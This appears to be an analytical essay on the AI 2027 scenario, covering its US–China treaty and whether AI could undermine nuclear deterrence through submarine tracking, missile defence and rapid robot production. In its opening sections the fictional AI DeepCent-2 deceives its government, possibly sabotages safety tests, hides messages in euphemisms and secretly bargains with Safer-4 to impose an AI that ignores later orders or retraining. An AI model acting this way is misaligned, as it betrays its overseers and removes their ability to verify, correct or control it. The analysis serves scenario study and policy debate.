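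Russia, which is far behind in AI, openly resents all this and hints at "strategic countermeasures". In arms control, "strategic" usually refers to long-range nuclear forces, so this sounds like a nuclear threat, but it could also mean sabotage or cyberattacks. Russia takes no part in the talks that follow, and AI 2027 never returns to the hint.

### The June summit fails

OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, by April. DeepCent follows with DeepCent-2, which is misaligned. China's leaders distrusted their AIs at first, but by June DeepCent-2 has produced a great deal of evidence that they can trust it. It is also advising the government and working within the armed forces.

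At a summit that month, some American delegates wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, and the Chinese delegates use laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The AIs steer the talks on both sides. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to share China's goals. US diplomats offer to prove this if China lets them examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then suggest tests that China could run in its own datacenters. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes.

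The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, and how long it has been in charge of security in those datacenters. After that, the talks make no further progress, and both countries keep building weapons. China can't safely let a rival inspect its most important military technology, and it can't check that technology by itself because the AI under suspicion controls the equipment.

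### The July bargain

In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government. It makes the approach easy to deny, perhaps by hiding the message in euphemisms in its public writing. It admits that it doesn't care about China at all. It wants to keep gathering power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information forever, spreading through space for resources. It regards the Chinese population as an annoyance and asks what Safer-4 will offer for them.

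Safer-4 replies that its own training worked and that it serves the Americans, who it expects will one day want to fill the universe with colonies. The two AIs then divide the rights to resources in space, and Safer-4 gets most of them because it and the United States are more powerful. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so Safer-4 can do almost anything there. In exchange for a few extra percent of space, DeepCent-2 will even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one loyal to the United States, and in 2030 the two AIs help bring down the existing government.

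AI 2027 compares the method to a calculation in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. It gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how the method could work. Suppose the resources are worth 100, a war would destroy 10 of them, and the American side would have an 80% chance of winning the other 90. By fighting, Safer-4 can expect 0.8 × 90, or 72, and DeepCent-2 can expect 18. If they split the resources 77 to 23 without fighting, each gets five more than it would expect from war.

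Human governments could reason the same way, but they may disagree about who would win, and neither can be sure the other will keep its promise. The two AIs don't trust each other either, so they need a way to enforce the bargain. They design a public treaty as cover. AI 2027 calls it a "decoy" and says it gives both countries "practically everything they want".

Consensus-1 enforces both the public treaty and the secret one. As in the race ending, the AIs will jointly design it, and both countries will install it under international monitoring. In the slowdown ending, its overriding purpose is to carry out the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. The new hardware can run only Consensus-1.

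Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the public treaty. The President therefore knows that DeepCent-2, China's main adviser, has betrayed China, while Chinese leaders don't. A footnote discusses whether American officials could convince China of this by saying so while connected to an AI-designed lie detector. China would not trust a detector that American AIs had built, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged one built in China. The White House also has little reason to try, since the secret bargain favours it.

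Both governments accept the treaty because the speed of AI progress alarms them, their publics want a deal, and the AIs convince them that each country can verify the other's compliance. Verification was the obstacle in December. Chinese leaders now accept the verification plan largely because they trust the assurances of an AI that is working against them.

The ending therefore avoids war partly because China's AI is disloyal. A loyal Chinese superintelligence might still have made a deal, since avoiding war would benefit China too. But it would presumably have asked for protection for the Chinese government, which DeepCent-2 is willing to betray, and the United States might have refused. AI 2027 doesn't explore that case.

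### Replacing the chips

In August, chip factories start converting to the new tamper-evident design. Each country upgrades its datacenters in stages, so that both finish at about the same time and neither can gain by breaking the deal partway through. The work takes several months, but tensions ease before it is finished. AI 2027 says that war "has been averted for now, and perhaps forever" if everyone keeps to the plan.

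The swap is supposed to be stable for the same reason as in the race ending: a country that cheats when the swap is 30% complete would face its own new chips as well as its rival's. That works if the countries start with equal computing power, but in this ending their shares are very unequal. The table assumes the fivefold ratio still holds, with 50 units for the United States and 10 for China, and shows how much computing power a cheater would control and how much it would face.

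| Share of chips replaced | If the US cheats | If China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 10 | 10 against 50 |
| 30% | 35 against 25 | 7 against 53 |
| 40% | 30 against 30 | 6 against 54 |
| 50% | 25 against 35 | 5 against 55 |

China is outmatched throughout. The United States keeps an advantage until 40% of the chips have been replaced, so replacing the example figure of 30% would restrain China but not the United States. In October the new chips are still only "a significant minority of the total", which could be above or below 40%.

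A footnote in AI 2027 suggests a partial answer, which is to replace the most important chips first. If the first 30% of chips did half of the work that matters, the United States would already have 25 units against 35. American leaders also have less reason to cheat than the table suggests, because the secret bargain already gives them most of what they could win. Computing power is also only a rough measure of strength. A fight would depend too on which drones, factories and soldiers each side controlled, and the table leaves out nuclear weapons.

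The plan can work even if inspectors miss some chips. Once a supermajority of chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a hard civil war against its own machines, which also makes the treaty very difficult to leave. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks whether AIs could end war by editing each other to want to obey a treaty, and whether people might then be locked into an arrangement they never intended. This happens to China's leaders in the slowdown ending, because they help install a machine that enforces a bargain they have never seen.

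### What the treaty covers

AI 2027 names only AIs and chips as the subjects of the treaty. The treaty replaces one kind of AI with another, limits what the new chips can run, and lets monitors check the change. AI 2027 doesn't mention warheads, submarines or missile defences as part of it, or any rule about when either country may use nuclear weapons. Missiles are among the weapons the zones produce in May, but they aren't in the terms of the treaty.

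AI 2027 never lists the treaty's public terms, and nothing in the story suggests that the negotiators limited nuclear weapons or that Consensus-1 takes control of either arsenal. Giving both countries "practically everything they want" could include such limits, and Consensus-1 could enforce a cap on warheads as well as any other promise. The story leaves open whether a treaty enforced this way could keep the peace between two countries that still have their warheads.

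The treaty's effect on other weapons is unclear. AI 2027 mentions in its September section that the arms buildup slowed over the summer, but it doesn't make this a term of the treaty. In October the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially. The race ending's deal uses the same device and is more explicit about arms.

| | Slowdown ending, 2028 | Race ending, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
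| AIs that design the deal | One aligned, one misaligned | Both misaligned |
| Governments that know the real terms | The United States | Neither |
| Conventional arms | Buildup slows, with no stated limit | Both countries agree to end the buildup |
| What Consensus-1 serves | The secret bargain, which mostly favours the United States | The goals of the two AIs |
| Nuclear forces | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

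In both endings, governments and monitors would see new chips, a new AI and a promise of peace. The important difference is that in the slowdown ending, Safer-4 can check the design of Consensus-1 for the Americans, though nobody does the same for China.

*AI 2040*, a later work by the AI Futures Project, recommends a different kind of US–China deal, which relies on inspection by both governments and doesn't need an AI that outranks them. It is set in a world where superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the two countries would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to datacenters that each could inspect. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the agreement collapsed, the datacenters built under it should be destroyed, so that neither country could resume the race with much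 more computing power than before. He and his colleagues give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Plan A also deals with nuclear weapons, but only at the end. Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AIs are fully aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, including nuclear launches. Elected and party leaders would still run day-to-day policy, but if they ordered a launch for no reason, an AI could refuse.

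## Could the weapons in the scenario disarm a nuclear power?

In both endings, leaders fear that AI could soon take away a country's ability to retaliate. *AI 2027* offers little engineering detail to support that fear. Its most specific idea is undersea drones meant to hunt missile submarines. An attacker would also have to destroy the missiles on trucks and in silos before launch, and shoot down any it missed.

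### Finding a submarine

Seawater blocks radar and most radio, so navies search mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which works even on a silent submarine. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 km. But a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the submarine, so it has a chance to leave (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). Submarines also keep getting quieter, which makes them harder to find with passive sonar. In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

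Detection software can miss a real submarine or report one that isn't there. When searching a large, noisy area, it must decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. If it makes a million of these decisions an hour and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000, it will report ten nonexistent submarines an hour, or 240 a day, in an ocean that might contain eight real ones. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more faint targets. Longer microphone arrays and more listening time improve this trade-off but don't remove it.

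A moving target makes the search harder still. A searcher that covers an area in parallel strips will eventually pass over a stationary object, but a submarine may move into a strip that has already been searched. If one full sweep takes time T, the standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding the submarine by time t as 1 − e^(−t/T). The chance is 63% after T and 95% after 3T, and it never reaches 100%.

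A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance fades with the cube of distance, so detecting it from twice as far takes an instrument eight times as sensitive. Ordinary magnetometers have a range of a few hundred metres, though Pimpale reports that China developed a superconducting one in 2017 with a range of 6 km. Satellites with lidar, which measures reflected laser light, could find submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or sea ice. Satellite radar can sometimes pick up a wake, but Stefanick found no available evidence that it can reliably track deep, slow-moving missile submarines in the open ocean.

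### What a small drone could do

The scenario's drones have to find a submarine and then follow it. Whether they find one depends almost entirely on how far away each drone can detect it. For illustration, 3,000 drones might search 20 million square kilometres of ocean at 3 knots. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in.

| Assumed detection range | One full sweep | 95% chance of finding a given submarine | Drones needed to watch the whole area at once |
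|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 5 days | 15 days | about 250,000 |
| 1 km | 25 days | 75 days | more than 6 million |

These figures assume perfect sensors, no false alarms and submarines that don't try to evade detection. With a range of 5 km, the "few thousand" drones in *AI 2027* are a reasonable guess for the search alone. With a range of 1 km they probably aren't, since a submarine may return to port before they find it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of vehicles. Some would have to work in contested waters, where the other side could interfere with them.

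Small drones also detect sound poorly, because they have no room for long microphone arrays and their sensors sit close to their own noisy motors. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that goes twice as fast drains its battery about eight times as quickly and covers about a quarter of the distance. A submarine can cruise for months on its reactor. Pimpale suggests giving drones small reactors or generators that run on radioactive decay, which might take a year or more to develop.

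Communication may be the most awkward problem for the plan in the footnote. The drones are supposed to strike together on command, but seawater blocks ordinary radio as well as radar, and very-low-frequency radio reaches only tens of metres down. A drone could report its position by sound, but a signal loud enough for distant friendly forces to hear would also reveal the drone to the submarine's defenders. A strike at a time fixed in advance would not need a final order, but nobody could confirm that every drone was still in place.

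AI would help most with autonomy. A drone trailing a submarine has to decide by itself what it is hearing, how closely to follow and what to do when it loses contact. Pimpale thinks a sufficiently intelligent tracking system could plausibly fit on a small vehicle. The submarine's crew can respond by leading any follower past friendly ships and sensors, a tactic the Soviet navy called "delousing".

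Drones could wait for missile submarines outside their ports instead of searching the ocean for them. America's missile submarines have only two home bases, and Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of long-range drones to track them through chokepoints. This looks like the most practical way to find the submarines with drones. But the drones would be where the United States can most easily look for them, and the United States already escorts its submarines to a safe place to dive.

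### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

The United States has followed missile submarines with crewed vessels before. Satellites and radio intercepts showed when a Soviet submarine was preparing to sail. Seabed microphones off northern Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom then detected it. *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I* describes how an American attack submarine, built to hunt ships and other submarines, would try to follow it for the rest of its patrol. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

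Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* concludes from this record, and from American work on tracking mobile missiles, that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Their history is the best evidence that a missile submarine at sea isn't automatically safe. It also shows that outsiders can misjudge the balance for decades, because the side that is ahead has good reason to keep its advantage secret.

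But the American success depended on conditions that the Soviet navy could change. According to the history quoted in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), it required Soviet submarines to stay noisy, keep patrolling in open seas, and never realise how often they were being followed. Cote (2000), in *The Third Battle*, calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American submarine hunting and the following decade one of "acoustic parity". As the range of their missiles grew, Soviet submarines also withdrew to bastions, waters near home where their own navy could threaten any hunter. In 1985 an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute called that retreat a tribute to American skill.

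Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for a time, but he says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. The number of attack submarines the United States could use for tracking fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and they would have many other jobs in a war.

### What recent studies say about AI and the ocean

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, an academic study, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only combination that improves detection is AI applied to passive sonar, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. In another recent academic study, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because countries can install and maintain new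 sensors more easily near their own coasts than across a distant ocean. Equipment that might find an enemy's missile submarines can also protect a country's own from the vessels hunting them.

Others disagree. An article from City St George's, University of London, describes how vibrations in ordinary internet cables could turn them into ocean-wide microphones, and how cheap uncrewed ships could carry many sensors. According to Asia Times, the engineer David Stupples thinks such developments could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a Chinese project with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. Chinese articles have suggested that a system like this could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British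 defence think tank, reply that such a system would need many interconnected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on what each target sounds like.

Warming oceans could also make submarines harder to find, at least with sonar. NATO scientists have modelled how warmer surface water bends sound downward, and their results suggest that sonar ranges could shrink sharply in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

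Sanchez and Stefanick give good reasons to doubt that drones built around today's sensors could follow every missile submarine. But they assess only technologies that people can already describe, so they can't rule out something nobody has thought of, which is what Kokotajlo expects from an army of superintelligences. A new sensor would still need a physical trace to detect, and the known traces either fade quickly or get lost in noise. Neutrinos, particles that stream out of any running reactor and pass straight through water, may be an exception, but they are extremely hard to detect. One existing detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is somewhat optimistic about much smaller ones, though the most promising mechanism may not be physically possible.

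### Missiles on trucks and in silos

China and Russia, unlike the United States, also put long-range missiles on trucks. In peacetime they keep the trucks in garrisons at known locations, so an attacker would have to hunt for them only if it attacked during a crisis or if the owner had begun to keep them on the road.

A truck carrying a missile launcher is far easier to see than a submarine, and commercial radar satellites can already image moving vehicles of that size. The gaps between satellite images protect it. A launcher driving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km ten minutes after the last sighting, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After half an hour, roughly the current gap between radar satellites, the area is nine times as large. An attacker must then bombard all the roads in that area or keep watching the launcher until the attacker's weapons land. A large enough group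 of satellites could watch continuously, and the United States plans to start launching one in 2028.

The defender's best countermeasures are cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official and the other guest in the interview by 80,000 Hours, cites Thomas MacDonald's research on decoy trucks and netting over roads. Pimpale agrees that these measures would work and that a country could put them in place within months. He then describes how the attacker might respond. Covering a road with metal mesh and fabric creates a tunnel that blocks radar and cameras, but the attacker could use lidar to detect exhaust gases leaking out. The defender could then seal the tunnel or run the launchers on electricity. By that point, the defender has turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive set of fixed shelters, like those the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and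 abandoned. Pimpale counts this as a gain for the attacker, but the gain is limited because he also expects many launchers in such tunnels to survive.

Silos can't move, so their missiles depend on thick concrete and on being launched before an attack lands. The concrete gives less protection against more accurate missiles. A 5-kiloton warhead can destroy a hardened silo if the missile typically lands within 50 metres of its target, and about 0.3 kilotons is enough if it lands within 10 to 15 metres. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to consider it.

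The attacker could also strike too quickly for the defender to launch its missiles before they are hit. Missiles fired on a low, flat path from submarines near the coast could reach targets deep inland within about ten minutes. In a 2006 study that Pimpale discusses, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubted that Russian leaders could understand an attack and respond in less than 15 minutes. But the American strike on Russia they imagined used 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points. The United States has 1,770 deployed today, so it would have to load more warheads from its reserve or make each warhead more effective. It would also have to move submarines and bombers into position over months without Russia noticing.

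### Attacks on command systems

An attacker that can't destroy every weapon might try to stop the order to use them. The American network for warning leaders and passing on their orders has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, radio stations, aircraft and bunkers. AI won't help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, whose location may already be known. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way to attack the network, and the hardest to judge.

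He gives three reasons for doubt. The target networks are probably among the best-defended a state has, with backups that run different software. The malware would have to stay hidden inside them for a long time, and a defender who found it might conclude that an attack had begun. The attacker also couldn't test the malware on the real networks and would have to rely on a model built from incomplete knowledge. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney adds that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks altogether.

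Keeping nuclear systems off the internet doesn't fully protect them. Pimpale notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, spread to machines with no internet connection, and that much nuclear command software is old and almost certainly contains flaws. In his article for the magazine AI Frontiers, he still thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects confusion and delay instead. He cites the software flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what AI can do.

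Some nuclear weapons are easier to cut off from their commanders than others. Buried cables to missile silos are cheap to duplicate. Submerged American submarines depend on very-low-frequency radio, whose land transmitters are large, fixed targets. The aircraft that would replace those transmitters are probably parked in peacetime, and they broadcast at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1,800 for the land stations, so an enemy might be able to jam their signals.

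Cutting a submarine off doesn't disarm it, though. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system, by Pimpale's account, can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership is gone. He guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes. That could be long enough to destroy missiles in their silos, but a submarine crew can wait weeks before firing.

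### Interceptors and Golden Dome

The attacker's last chance to prevent retaliation is to shoot down whatever the enemy manages to launch. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each with an estimated 55% chance of hitting a warhead. They are meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Russia's missile defense system covers only Moscow, and China has no publicly known nationwide system.

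Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme, is supposed to go much further by putting interceptors in orbit. These would hit a missile in its first minutes of flight, while its engine is still burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. The idea goes back to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1987 proposal for 10,000 orbiting interceptors that the United States cancelled in 1993. According to Pimpale, Golden Dome is still under development, and the number of interceptors it will have is not yet public. The American interceptors of 2029 in *AI 2027* would therefore have to come from a programme that is still largely at the planning stage.

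Orbiting interceptors are poorly suited to stopping salvos, because most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment and each can be used only once. A submarine can fire about one missile a minute. Pimpale estimates that if stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000.

Pimpale nevertheless estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost only about $20 billion, half for launching them and half for building them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. The two figures don't cover the same things, since Pimpale leaves out sensors, operations and replacements. He also assumes that launching a kilogram will cost $100 instead of today's $1,600 and that an interceptor will cost $100,000. Brilliant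 Pebbles interceptors would have cost around $1.2 million each in today's money. At that price and today's launch costs, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $280 billion. Most of the saving on launches comes from cheaper rockets, and much of the saving on interceptors comes from AI.

### The survival calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of destroying all eight, which leaves about a one in three chance that at least one survives.

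If 30 warheads survive and the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, and on average three get through. If each surviving submarine fires 30 warheads, these defences raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 66% to only about 68%.

To have a 95% chance of stopping all 30 warheads, the attacker's defences would need to stop each one 99.8% of the time. Interceptors that hit 55% of the time could do this with eight shots per warhead, or 240 in total. These would cost about $17 billion at the $70 million each that an official quoted in 2011, or about $0.7 billion at the $3 million each that Pimpale forecasts AI will make possible. But if each warhead arrives with nine decoys that the sensors can't tell apart from it, the attacker needs 2,400 interceptors, which would cost about $7 billion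 even at the lower price. A superpower could afford that, but the country under attack can add more decoys, and it doesn't need AI to build them.

These calculations assume that the attacks on each submarine succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely because a single network of sensors and software would guide all eight. Suppose the network has a 90% chance of working properly, in which case it destroys each submarine with 99% probability. In the other 10% of cases, the defender has found a way to fool it, and that probability drops to 59%. The average for each submarine is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all eight rises from 66% to 83% because the successes now tend to occur together. The failures also tend to occur together, and when the defender fools the network, about three submarines survive on average.

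The same applies to interceptors. If there is a 90% chance that they all work and a 10% chance that a new type of decoy defeats them all, the chance that no warhead gets through is 90% instead of 4%, and the chance that all 30 arrive is 10%. Shared systems make a perfect strike more likely but a failed one much worse. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead helps far less if one flaw makes all eight miss. The attacker would need to know how likely such a flaw is, but it can't rehearse the strike against the enemy's real submarines, decoys and networks.

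### Where the two sides of the argument differ

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. An attacker has to find submarines, missile trucks and silos all at once, with almost no room for error, and the physics of the ocean makes submarines hard to find. The defender only has to create enough doubt to make an attack look too risky, and it can often do so with netting, decoys or faster trucks, without matching its rival's AI. AI trained to recognise decoys would need reliable data about them, which the defender will hide or falsify. Even if a missile shield worked perfectly, a country might still deliver nuclear weapons by undersea drone or smuggle them in. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods before defenders adapt.

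The Modern War Institute also argues that AI could aid deception, by running underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine or by feeding false images into a satellite system. Improvements in AI would then help both the side that is hiding and the side that is searching, and it could be hard to tell who was ahead.

In the IAPS analysis, Delaney writes that neutralising a nuclear arsenal before the enemy notices may be too hard even for an early superintelligence. Tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers, for example, would probably miss some and leave dozens of usable warheads. But this comes from a list of arguments for and against, and he says he doesn't endorse them all. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.

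Pimpale accepts that no country can find all of another's submarines today and that no single new sensor will change this. He argues that satellites, interceptors and accurate missiles rely on known technology, and that countries haven't built them on the necessary scale because of the cost. Much of that cost is office work. In the AI Frontiers article, Pimpale shows that research and administration make up about half or more of spending at two American rocket companies. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

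If AI does most of this work for one country and not for its rival, that country's interceptors could become cheaper than the rival's missiles. A defence that has to fire a $10 million interceptor at every $1 million missile will lose to an enemy that keeps building missiles, but it would win if each interceptor cost $100,000. Pimpale's two pieces make the same case at different lengths, so they shouldn't count as independent opinions. He concedes that AI may be much better at designing an interceptor than at running the factory that makes 100,000 of them, and that the strike itself would take months of secret coordination.

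The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a successful strike, and less about physics than it first appears. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would want to be nearly certain of destroying everything, because one submarine can ruin a country. Pimpale thinks an attacker can miss a submarine or a few missile trucks if its interceptors stop what they fire. His argument therefore depends heavily on missile defence being cheap and able to tell warheads from decoys. Without such a defence, the attacker would again need a near-perfect strike, which the studies by Sanchez and Stefanick suggest is very unlikely at sea.

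They also differ on whose costs will fall. Pimpale argues persuasively that AI could make satellites and interceptors cheaper, but nets over roads and balloons shaped like warheads are already cheap. AI would have to reduce the attacker's costs a great deal to give the attacker the cost advantage. Finally, Pimpale assumes that AI in the mid-2030s falls short of superintelligence and that there is a clear gap between the two countries. The AIs in the scenario are far more capable, but in the race ending both countries have one.

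### China's force and the American one

An attacker would have the best chance in a surprise attack on China in peacetime. China may have only one missile submarine on patrol, with about a dozen warheads. Under the same illustrative odds, the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying the submarine and, if that fails, a 90% chance of stopping each of 12 warheads. This gives it about a 96% chance of suffering no damage from the sea. China's trucks would be in their garrisons, and most of its warheads would be in storage, away from the missiles.

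Even then the submarine would be a hard target. It would probably be in the South China Sea or the Yellow Sea, which would give the United States a smaller area to search, but that area would be full of Chinese ships and aircraft, and possibly mines. In 2018 a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress that the navy couldn't be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis. The submarines have probably become quieter since then.

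China can also leave its peacetime posture. If it sends 50 launchers out on the road with their warheads, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 8%. On average, two or three would survive, and some of those missiles may carry several warheads. By 2028 in the scenario, with both countries arming as fast as they can, Chinese leaders would have strong reason to disperse their launchers and send more submarines to sea. China's deterrent depends more on having enough warning to do this than on submarines at sea.

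The American force is harder to disarm in almost every respect. Destroying its 400 silos at two warheads each would take 800 warheads, and China has 620 in total. The United States normally has about eight or nine missile submarines at sea across two oceans, so China would need the global search that Sanchez and Stefanick consider very unlikely to work. Each submarine carries at least 80 warheads, and China currently has no nationwide defence that could stop any of them. Even if China could stop 90%, about eight warheads from a single surviving submarine would get through.

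The United States is more vulnerable than China in one respect, because it keeps no nuclear missiles on trucks. If its submarines could be found at sea, it would be left with silos and bombers at known bases. To exploit this, China would need a breakthrough in ocean sensing, many more warheads and a national missile defence. The United States already has enough warheads to threaten China's land-based missiles and would mainly need better sensors and interceptors. With the arsenals of 2026, Chinese leaders therefore have more reason to fear an AI-assisted first strike than do the American officers whom Agent-5 warns about one.

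## Could the weapons be built before the other side adapts?

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the two countries fit what would normally be decades of rearmament into one or two years. A new weapon can disarm a country only if it is ready before that country can counter it. How quickly each side can build weapons and defences therefore matters as much as what the weapons can do.

### The scenario's production figures

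In the scenario, robot production begins in converted car factories and rises from 100,000 to a million a month during 2028. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early that year, so a fraction of a percent of its shares is enough to buy all the factories it needs.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors base their estimate on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligences could do this about five times faster by guiding every worker over the phone and tracking every supplier, but they stress that they are very uncertain. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of Willow Run, a Ford plant that was finishing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked for it. He is sceptical that superintelligence could do in one year what took three in the 1940s.

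The scenario's robot economy would double in size in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster if it could trade with the human economy. The estimate starts from Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons. If a factory can produce its own weight in goods in under a year, a fully robotic economy might copy itself as quickly. The comparison is rough because machine tools are harder to make than cars.

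Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure with a better method. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 would double its output roughly every year. But he also finds that because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them, total output would at first take several years to double, and electricity generation about four years. In the race ending, the robot economy is only about a year old when the two countries make their deal. Robots would not yet have built many new factories, so most of the weapons of 2029 would have to come from converted ones.

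The "few months" in Agent-5's promise to the US military could refer to when the American weapons will be ready or to how soon the Chinese threat will arrive. Either way, the promise assumes that a country can put new weapons into service within months.

### How the figures compare with real factories

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ask how production would respond if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027. Their start date is close to the story's, but they assume human managers. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. *AI 2027* reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, at least two years earlier. A fivefold speed-up would shorten their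 three years to about seven months, so the scenario needs both an optimistic version of their forecast and the full speed-up.

The comparison is a little unfair to the scenario, because its robots include vehicles and factory machinery. The world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, but it also made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners.

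Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. That supports the figure of 100,000 robots a month from a tenth of American plants, but it means a million a month would take about as much floor space as the entire US car industry. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, compares weights instead. A car weighs about 1,500 kg and a robot about 80 kg, so even if conversion wastes half the capacity, plants could make about nine robots in place of each car. On that basis, a tenth of the plants could make over 900,000 a month. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of Todd's estimate object that a humanoid robot has more motors and joints than a whole car, so comparing weights overstates how many robots the plants could make.

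Those joints are the most likely bottleneck. Each needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that reduces a motor's speed to increase its force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so 12 million would take 24 times that output. They think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand explodes.

Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can switch products in six to ten months. At five times the speed, that switch would take five to nine weeks. The story leaves out the possibility that China's faster construction could offset part of an American lead in AI.

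Arms production has recently grown far more slowly than it does in the scenario. American and European output of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. Small drone production did better in absolute terms, starting in workshops and passing two million a year. This makes small attack drones the most plausible of the scenario's weapons.

Some writers expect faster growth than Denain and Rivière do. *The industrial explosion* argues that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replace them. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts AI 2027* finds the scenario too conservative because it has human-sized robots building factories for more human-sized robots. But a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points out that Waymo has working self-driving cars and will still need years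 to expand, because factories and permits take time. Special economic zones would remove the permit delays, but factories would still take time to build. On this evidence, a million robots a month seems possible soon after superintelligence arrives, but 2028 looks early for it.

### What faster design cannot shorten

Building robots is easier than building a system that can disarm a nuclear power. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, eight for design and paperwork and two for physical tests. If AI does the design and paperwork instantly, the programme still takes two years, and more intelligence can speed it up further only by shortening the tests. Pimpale cites this principle, known as Amdahl's law, and expects experiments to end up limiting the pace of research. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to be able to disarm a rival.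 The AIs he considers are weaker than the story's superintelligences, which need fewer tests because they have better simulations but still need some real-world experience.

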